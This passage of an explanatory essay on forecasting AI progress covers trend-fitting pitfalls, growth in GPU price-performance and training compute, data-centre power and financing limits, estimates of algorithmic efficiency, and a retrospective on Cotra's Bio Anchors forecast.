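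A forecaster also has to choose whether to fit the trend to record-setting models or typical ones. A series of record-setting models can never fall, and one exceptional release at the end can tilt the whole line. Such a series suits forecasts of when a laboratory will first have a model that can settle insurance claims, but the typical product on sale is a better guide to when insurers will routinely use one. Release schedules cause a further problem, because a developer that splits one large advance into four small releases adds points to the chart without making faster progress.

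Growth rates sometimes change permanently. Moore originally observed that the number of components on a chip doubled every year, and *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density* recounts how this slowed to a doubling every two years. Such a structural break is easier to see decades later than while it is happening. A line with a bend in it will always fit at least as well as a straight one, since it has more parameters to adjust. One remedy is to penalise the extra parameters and check that the bend doesn't depend on a few points. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* deletes a random fifth of the data a few thousand times and counts how often the bent line is still preferred.

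A harder test is whether the bent line predicts later data better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of AI capability, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured the errors over the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. It also varied the data, using only record-setting models in one version and only the main numbered releases of three developers in another. Three of the measures showed an acceleration in every version. A pair of straight lines described those three best, one for reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep.

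The acceleration was probably real, but its size is much less certain, because several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. The three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have concentrated their training. The fourth, based on machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. These results don't show that progress on insurance claims has sped up. Several measures that accelerate together also don't count as separate confirmations. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the 2024 acceleration in two well-known measures may come from a flaw they share.

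### Signs of a bad fit

The simplest check is to look at the gaps between the points and the fitted line. If the points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, growth has been speeding up and a straight line will forecast too low. A long run of points on one side suggests that shocks persist, so the usual error bars will be too narrow. It is also a bad sign if removing one point moves the forecast date by years.

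A close fit to past data is weak evidence that a trend will forecast well. Nagy and colleagues tested six laws, and one of them, William Nordhaus's combination of Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final ranking. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found that four curves fit METR's time-horizon data about equally well. The straight line has models reaching tasks that take a human 125 years by July 2032 on average. A quadratic curve gives December 2029, and a curve that levels off almost never reaches that length. When the data can't separate the curves, forecasters should publish the dates from every plausible curve, along with their reasons for preferring one.

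Even when a trend line is straight, its unit of measurement may be flawed. Television sets have improved so much that the price of "one television" hardly measures the same thing over time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a growth rate measured over the first range is a poor guide to growth over the second.

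If a series is long enough, a forecaster can hindcast it by hiding the last few years, forecasting them and counting how many of the actual values fall inside the stated range. If a 90% range contains only half of them, it is too narrow. For most AI series, a forecaster can hide only a year or two, so even a good result is only weak evidence that a forecast range for 2044 is wide enough.

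## Chip price-performance and training compute

The 2044 date for the claims model depends on chip price-performance growing by 49% a year. Researchers who measured the same trend in other ways got between 26% and 50%, depending on which chips they counted, what prices they used and how they treated number formats. Outsiders could estimate the compute used in most large training runs until early 2025, but since then they have mostly been guessing.

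### What a dollar of chip buys

The simplest method is to list every chip model with its price and rated speed, then fit a line. Epoch AI did this for 470 graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that does most AI work, released between 2006 and 2021. It found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For a subset of 26 GPUs that researchers had used in notable machine-learning work, it doubled every 2.07 years, though the 95% interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate partly reflected laboratories buying better chips as their budgets grew, and settled on about 2.5 years. Earlier GPU studies had estimated doubling times between 1.5 and 4.4 years.

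In such a list each chip model counts once, whether customers bought a hundred of it or a million. The 49% figure instead weights chips by how much buyers spent on them. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much rated speed per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. It would set a record in a list of models, but it made up less than 3% of that quarter's spending, so it hardly moves the weighted average. The comparison also overstates Google's advantage, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay, including Nvidia's high margin. If buyers switched to chips with thinner margins, measured price-performance would jump once without growing any faster afterwards.

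Number format matters because chips handle shorter numbers faster. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers will usually manage two quadrillion on 8-bit numbers and four quadrillion on 4-bit ones. A chart that uses 16-bit speeds for old chips and 4-bit speeds for new ones therefore shows a fourfold improvement even if the chips are equally good. Epoch AI avoids this by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, which gives the same result for all three formats. The gain from shorter numbers is real, since developers save compute by using them, but they can halve 16 bits only four times before reaching a single bit.

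Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, studied 102 Nvidia chips released up to 2025. They criticise "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, because it mixes number formats and so makes progress look nearly twice as fast as it was. For 16-bit numbers alone, speed grew by 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Release prices rose by about 15% a year, so speed per dollar grew by only 41% a year. For 32-bit numbers, speed per dollar grew by 31% a year. Counting the speedup from a feature that skips zeros raises both per-dollar rates by eight or nine percentage points, but the feature helps only when at least half the values in the data are zero.

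| What the researchers measured | Growth in speed per dollar | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 32-bit | 33% a year | 2.46 years | 2006–2021 | Epoch AI |
| 26 GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 40% a year | 2.07 years | 2006–2021 | Epoch AI |
| The best GPU per dollar in each month, 32-bit | 26% a year | 2.95 years | 2006–2021 | Epoch AI |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 32-bit | 31% a year | 2.5 years | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
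| Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 41% a year | 2.0 years | 2007–2025 | Del Sozzo and colleagues |
| AI chips weighted by spending, adjusted for format | 49% a year | 1.7 years | 2023–2025 | Epoch AI |

The 49% is an average over a slow period and a fast one. Until mid-2024 price-performance grew by only 6% a year. Then it roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. According to Epoch AI, the older H100 and H200 fell from 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024 to 1% at the end of 2025, when Blackwell accounted for 79%. A forecaster who extrapolated the earlier rate would have expected a thousandfold improvement to take 119 years, compared with ten years at the later rate. The series covers only one such change of generation, so a forecaster can't tell from it how often they happen.

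The forecast here also depends on the fitting method. Rated speed per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, or 40% a year. A random walk with drift would use this rate, which moves the 2044 date to 2047.

Chips may not be able to improve a thousandfold. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites a 2023 theoretical analysis that found room for at least another 50-fold improvement in AI hardware. At 49% a year, chips would improve 50-fold in about ten years. A larger gain is possible, and competition can also lower prices, but a forecast that relies on chips alone until 2044 assumes an improvement 20 times as large as the analysis supports.

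Price-performance is more useful for forecasting when an existing system will become cheap to run. If a model that settles claims needs $40,000 worth of chips today, it would need $10,000 worth in three and a half years if price-performance improves by 49% a year. This assumes that arithmetic speed is the bottleneck. A model writing text has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory speed per dollar grew by less than 8% a year, and even at 8% the same fall in cost would take 18 years. Recent data are more encouraging. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on FLOP per dollar can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic.

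Most users also rent their computing, and over a year or two a shortage can raise rents enough to outweigh the gains from a better generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were heading for nearly $700 billion of capital spending that year and still couldn't meet demand.

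### Estimating the compute in a training run

Training compute is easy to estimate when a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the amount of text it learned from. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer discloses its chips and running time instead, multiplying the chips' combined speed by the running time gives an estimate.

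Researchers usually have neither for the leading commercial models. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a ninefold range, based on Anthropic's comments suggesting that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars. It based its estimate for the later Claude Opus 4 on the probable compute of an older Anthropic model, and labels the result speculative. To estimate the cost of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, among other evidence. It estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The high ends of these ranges give 4.6 times as much chip time as the low ends.

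OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, data and compute, citing competition and safety, and other leading developers have become similarly guarded. It has also become harder to say where one training run ends and another begins. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) notes that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all continue the training of one base model, so the same early compute would count toward all three. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold yearly growth in training compute is measured until about then and largely extrapolated afterwards. Regulators who set legal thresholds in FLOP face the same uncertainty.

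### How much of the growth is money

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, which gives each one's share of the growth in training compute. The growth factor is 3.5 for training cost (ln 3.5 ≈ 1.25) and 1.49 for price-performance (ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40). Higher spending therefore accounts for about 76% of the growth and better price-performance for about 24%.

The 2031 date for the claims model depends on this spending growth continuing. Over the 4.3 years that the thousandfold increase takes, the cost of a run rises by a factor of 3.5^4.3, or about 216. If the largest run now costs $500 million (a round number for illustration), one in early 2031 would cost about $108 billion.

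The extra money mostly buys more chips, and some of it pays to run them for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. This can't continue for long, because a developer whose run takes too long loses out to a rival who starts later with better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimated the limit at about nine months and expected runs to reach it around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. *AI in 2030* mentions reports that frontier runs have already settled at about two months. If runs stop getting longer and developers don't compensate with more chips, annual growth in training compute drops from a factor of 5 to about 3.6.

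The supply of chips grows more slowly than training compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which was not yet included in Nvidia's sales figures by July 2026. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which helps Google make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

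Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the chip supply only if they take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply.

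### Why the largest run has become a poorer indicator

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If the fivefold trend had held exactly, the largest model a year later would have used about five times as much training compute. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had predicted steady growth in the largest training runs. But in February 2026 the project guessed that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, while stressing that its uncertainty was very wide. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI took a smaller model and put more compute into its later training.

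That later training relies heavily on reinforcement learning. During pretraining, the initial stage, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as programming problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check. Developers also use a lot of compute to test methods before committing to a long run. Grok 4 illustrates the risk of skipping these tests. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that it lacked the better methods its rivals had found.

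Developers have also shifted compute towards running models, partly for economic reasons. Epoch AI estimates that with ten times as much training compute, a developer can get answers of the same quality using about a tenth of the compute per use. A company that uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to run it could instead use 10 for each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20. Another tenfold increase in training would take 100 units for training and 1 for running, bringing the total back to 101. To minimise its total, a company therefore keeps the two amounts similar, and if demand for answers rises sharply, both should grow.

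The size of a company's largest training run can diverge widely from its total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. At the end of that period, GPT-4.5 may still have been among the largest models anyone had trained. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for answering users. In 2024, most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced its models.

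Newer estimates suggest that the largest training runs are growing again. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, quotes a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the model took around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That would be twice the estimate for Grok 4 and close to Epoch AI's long-term trend. Leaked information also described Mythos as a new tier, larger than Anthropic's previous top models. But Greenblatt inferred the figure from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, and the analysis found no reliable estimates for other recent models. Growth most likely paused in 2025 and caught up in 2026, but there is barely enough evidence to support a trend line.

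Forecasters should now prefer total compute as an indicator of a developer's resources. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres for three consecutive years, at 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts. Other companies disclose less, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100 chips. That range is still narrower than outsiders can give for most recent training runs, and the total doesn't depend on how a company divides its compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving users.

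### Room to grow until 2030

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues in detail that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year and reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The trend has lasted since 2010, through large changes in method, and Epoch AI found no limit that would clearly stop it before 2030. Developers may run out of public human-written text before 2027, but they can add images, video and model-generated data. Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP also requires slower growth than the trend, because compute would need to grow only about 3.2 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 to get there by the beginning of 2030.

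Such a run would draw about 10 gigawatts, which only the largest power plants can produce. OpenAI's data centres together had less than a fifth of that at the end of 2025, although its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts. The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest site had been doubling every seven months, which would have meant a fourfold increase over the same period. Single sites may therefore be starting to fall behind the trend, unless somebody is building a larger one that researchers haven't identified. Developers can also split a run between sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. Limited power therefore seems more likely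 to delay the largest runs than to stop them.

Money is the harder limit. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, so 10 gigawatts would cost about $380 billion. *AI in 2030* had expected the cluster to cost about $200 billion. For now, lenders are willing to finance large projects. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the chip debt, which Broadcom had promised to support if Anthropic stopped paying, but wanted 8.5% on a smaller part without that promise. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. This seems right for the next year or two, but the arrangement needs suppliers with strong credit to share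 the risk, and they can't keep doing so as the sums grow. In June 2026, the five largest cloud companies were also on course to spend more on construction and equipment than their operations brought in, starting in the third quarter.

Growth in AI spending has to slow before 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy grow much faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute. If it had kept to its trend, that was four times as much as a year earlier. Four more years of that growth would take its spending to about $10 trillion a year, close to a tenth of the world's present output. Total AI capital spending, at about $1 trillion a year, would pass $8 trillion in the same time if it kept growing by 70% a year, the recent pace of the largest cloud companies.

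Epoch AI reached a similar view in May 2026, and was more cautious than *AI in 2030*. Once OpenAI and Anthropic are using most of the available chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require the world's AI spending to more than double each year. Even if spending stayed flat, compute would keep growing because companies would add new and better chips every year, and they could keep improving their models with the compute they had.

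Training compute is a good guide to the next two years or so, because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and many of the sites are already under construction. Beyond that, a forecaster should assume slower growth. If training compute grows fivefold a year until late 2028 and 2.5-fold a year after that, in line with recent chip sales, the thousandfold increase arrives around the end of 2032, instead of early 2031 if fivefold growth continued. That delay is small compared with the uncertainty about the thousandfold figure itself. Kurzweil based his compute threshold on an estimate of the brain's computing power. *AI in 2030* gives no date for AI that can do any mental task as well as a skilled person, because nobody knows how much compute it would take. The compute required also falls as developers find better methods, so a threshold set in raw FLOP goes out of date.

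## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given ability by two-thirds each year. The claims model, which would need a thousand times today's compute with today's methods, would then need 333 times after one year and 37 times after three. A forecast therefore depends as much on the growth of algorithmic efficiency as on the growth of compute, but published estimates of efficiency growth range from less than twofold a year to tenfold or more.

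### Reaching the same result with less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much compute it took to train later models to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model that started the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses include the right label for 79.1% of test pictures. They retrained the later models from public code and counted the operations each needed to reach that level. The most efficient, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as many operations per pass. The compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Moore's law gave an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

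Small choices affected this result a lot. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The choice of task matters even more. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same research, reports that a new translation design beat a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, a gain of almost fourfold a year.

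Retraining large models is expensive, so later researchers have mostly estimated progress statistically. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) returned to image recognition and fitted a model to published results. It estimated a halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 3.6 to 25 months. The rate is faster partly because this method also captures improvements in the software that runs the arithmetic on chips.

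Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, took the same approach to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen. Loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D increase:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants. To represent better methods, the researchers let parameters and words of text count for more every year, each by its own constant factor, and fitted the two factors to the data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the product of the two factors is the yearly gain in efficiency. The compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7-fold a year, which forecasters usually round to three.

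This fit covers only pretraining and assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any one time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concedes that this assumption is clearly false. It cites researcher Parker Whitfill's argument that the resulting bias could make the estimated growth rate too high or too low, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times lower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with a capability score that combines many benchmarks. They assumed that

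score = k × ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of a model's methods and data. To find k, they looked at families of models that a developer had trained in several sizes with one recipe, so that only compute varied. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. But the researchers had enough data for only three families, all of them Meta's Llama models, and these disagreed. Llama 2 alone implied a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. With statistical error included, the range was 1 to 50.

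Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated growth in algorithmic efficiency from METR's time horizons. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 a year in natural logarithms. In their data, 1% more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%, so effective compute must have grown by 1.19 / 0.454 = 2.62 a year, also in logarithms. If training compute grew fourfold a year (1.39 in logarithms), better methods accounted for the other 1.23, or 3.4-fold a year. These inputs are rounded, and their own data give 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 37. Their estimate has the advantage of counting some gains from post-training, the stages after pretraining such as reinforcement learning.

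| Fixed level of performance | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy, by experiment | 1.7× | Not given | 2012–2019 | Hernandez and Brown |
| Image recognition, by statistical fit | 2.5× | 1.4–10× (95%) | From 2012 | *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* |
| Loss in predicting text | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) | 2012–2023 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
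| Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1–50× (across model families) | To 2025 | Ho, Denain and colleagues |
| Time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) | 2019–2025 | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | Recent pace | Epoch AI |

Several of these estimates are near threefold a year, and forecasters disagree about whether the match makes them more credible. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats it as support. It pools training estimates with one based on the falling price of running models, which is 3.2-fold a year after correcting for cheaper chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that such numbers measure different things and match by coincidence. The second view is more convincing, because a method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train, and image recognition has little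 to do with hour-long programming tasks.

Comparisons between individual models are even less reliable. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in efficiency repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Better training data probably explains part of the gap. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with each combination of the public training recipes and text collections of 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹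 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying these gains suggests a 44-fold reduction, but switching from the 2019 recipe and data to those of 2025 gave only 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. They warn that small models benefit unusually from clean text, so the split may be different at the frontier.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also inflate the estimates. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's abilities at 3% of the teacher's training cost. A company copying an existing ability can save money this way, but the first developer of a claims model can't, because there is no better model to learn from.

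The rate for language models implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the gains to particular inventions. They ran ablations, which remove one improvement at a time and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Their model was a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with only 3.6 million parameters. Switching to an older way of encoding word order raised the compute requirement by 44%, an older optimiser (the rule for adjusting parameters) by 67%, and an older way of rescaling the numbers inside the network by 87%. Changing the schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training made less than 5% difference.

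These gains also overlapped. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but the modern Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older design that reads text one word at a time. Published estimates for improvements that the team couldn't test, such as better data, bring the total to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes. After subtracting the unavoidable loss, they found that a Transformer's loss is proportional to C^−0.093, where C is training compute, and an LSTM's to C^−0.067. An LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one.

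At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the extrapolated gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers is 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule of spending more compute on training text and less on extra parameters. All other improvements together contribute 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The first two depend on scale, and they account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, less than chips improved over a decade.

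The 3,360-fold estimate is very uncertain because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even if the curve still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The small-scale results are much more reliable because the team measured them directly, and they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a steady stream of small inventions produced most of the gain.

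Scale may matter even more than Gundlach and colleagues found. They assigned a constant twofold gain to mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies that put the gain at sevenfold and twentyfold, and in both the gain rises with compute. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can strengthen what it did. Nobody has measured this cleanly.

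Scale dependence also makes the measured rate depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers trained ever larger mixture-of-experts models and discovered nothing new, the developers' methods would still appear to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same methods would show no improvement relative to ordinary Transformers, whose disadvantage the researchers assumed to be the same at every scale. A forecaster who wants to know how much better next year's methods will be should therefore compare them with this year's methods, but very few published estimates make that kind of comparison.

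### When compute slows down

Forecasters usually calculate effective compute by multiplying trends. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to 10. They attribute the algorithmic gains to the combined effect of many incremental changes, but the ablations suggest the opposite.

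Multiplying the three trends together fairly describes a period in which all of them held. Using the same calculation to forecast a future in which compute grows more slowly assumes that efficiency will keep improving at its old pace, and there are two reasons to doubt that. If a method helps only in large training runs, developers gain less from it when runs stop growing. Researchers also need compute to test new methods, so slower growth in compute means slower growth in experiments.

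Whitfill and colleagues model the need for experiments with a standard equation from the economics of ideas. After a while, it settles into a simple relation:

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of compute for experiments

Both growth rates are in logarithms. The parameter λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If all of a developer's compute grows half as fast, efficiency and time horizons also grow half as fast. Using OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028, the researchers found that AI would be able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The equation assumes that compute is the only bottleneck. When they added human researchers, halving the growth of compute slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But the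 model still assumes that AI researchers don't find much better methods without more compute.

If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the thousandfold increase in effective compute that the claims model requires takes 2.6 years, until mid-2029. If budgets stop growing, training compute grows only as fast as chips improve, 1.49-fold a year. Effective compute then grows about 4.5-fold a year if efficiency still triples, and the model arrives in mid-2031. If efficiency growth instead slows in proportion to compute growth, it falls to 1.3-fold a year and the model arrives in early 2037.

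No evidence yet shows which of these dates is closer to the truth, because growth hasn't slowed in every use of compute. In 2025 models kept improving although the largest training runs barely grew, which is evidence that efficiency gains don't depend strictly on the size of the final run. Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But developers' total compute was still growing fast that year, and much of it went to experiments, so efficiency gains may still depend on compute for experiments. If budgets stall, efficiency gains seem likely to slow, but less than proportionally, since better data doesn't always require larger runs. A forecaster who assumes slower spending should give both dates.

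### The Bio Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* is the best-known case of a forecast that went wrong because of one quantity, algorithmic efficiency. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the figure, so the report averaged several guesses from biology, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Some were based on the brain's computing power and differed in how far ahead the model would have to plan. The highest, about 10⁴⁵ FLOP, was an estimate of all the computation in animal brains over evolution. Cotra then projected how much developers would spend, how cheap chips would become and how much methods would improve. The median date at which the available effective compute would reach the requirement was around 2050.

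In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviews how the model's assumptions held up. He relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the inputs used by Cotra, and by Tom Davidson in his 2023 update of the model, with Epoch AI's later data. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but they assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or a tripling each year. They also made a smaller error by not accounting for longer training runs. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data gave 10.7-fold.

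Cotra had taken the estimate mainly from Hernandez and Brown. Their halving time of 16 months corresponds to efficiency gains of nearly 70% a year, but Cotra adjusted this downwards. Cotra argued that researchers can work directly on a narrow task such as labelling pictures, but can't measure progress towards a transformative model that doesn't exist, and that such a model might need several separate advances. Cotra acknowledged having done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and having spent the least time on this part of the report. The reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, researchers had by then already found the easy savings on AlexNet's task, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve. The translation result, a gain of almost fourfold a year, was an early sign of this in 2020, though it covered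 only three years.

An error in a growth rate compounds. If the requirement is a million times the effective compute available today, the wait is:

- at 3.6-fold a year, ln 10⁶ / ln 3.6 = 13.8 / 1.28 = 10.8 years
- at 10.7-fold a year, ln 10⁶ / ln 10.7 = 13.8 / 2.37 = 5.8 years

Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the difference. The original total growth of 3.6-fold a year implies that physical compute grows about 2.8-fold (3.6 / 1.3). Changing only the algorithmic factor, from 1.3 to 3, raises the total to 8.3-fold a year and gives a wait of 6.5 years.

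Davidson's version of the model added the effect of AI on AI research, which moved the median ten years earlier, to 2043. When Crox reran it with Epoch AI's numbers, the median moved to 2030, which shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs. The 2030 forecast uses the threefold rate, which may not last if compute growth slows, and it relies on Cotra's guesses about how much compute is enough.

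Those guesses drew the sharpest criticism at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, doubted that biological quantities could be used to work out what an AI would need. He also expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, much as engineers in 1920 could build an aeroplane that no amount of effort would have produced in 1900. He argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones sooner, so the forecast date should be earlier.

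Alexander replies that the anchors hardly affected the result, because the extreme ones cancelled out. Using only the middle one, which assumes the brain's computing power and a planning horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. Progress since 2020 has also come largely from more compute, with no new approach of the kind Yudkowsky described. Alexander grants that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date. But if the extreme anchors cancel, the forecast rests on the middle one, which nobody has shown to be right. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, are a partial exception to the smooth trend, because they gain ability by using more compute when they answer, which a model of training compute doesn't count. Alexander considers that change too small to explain the error.

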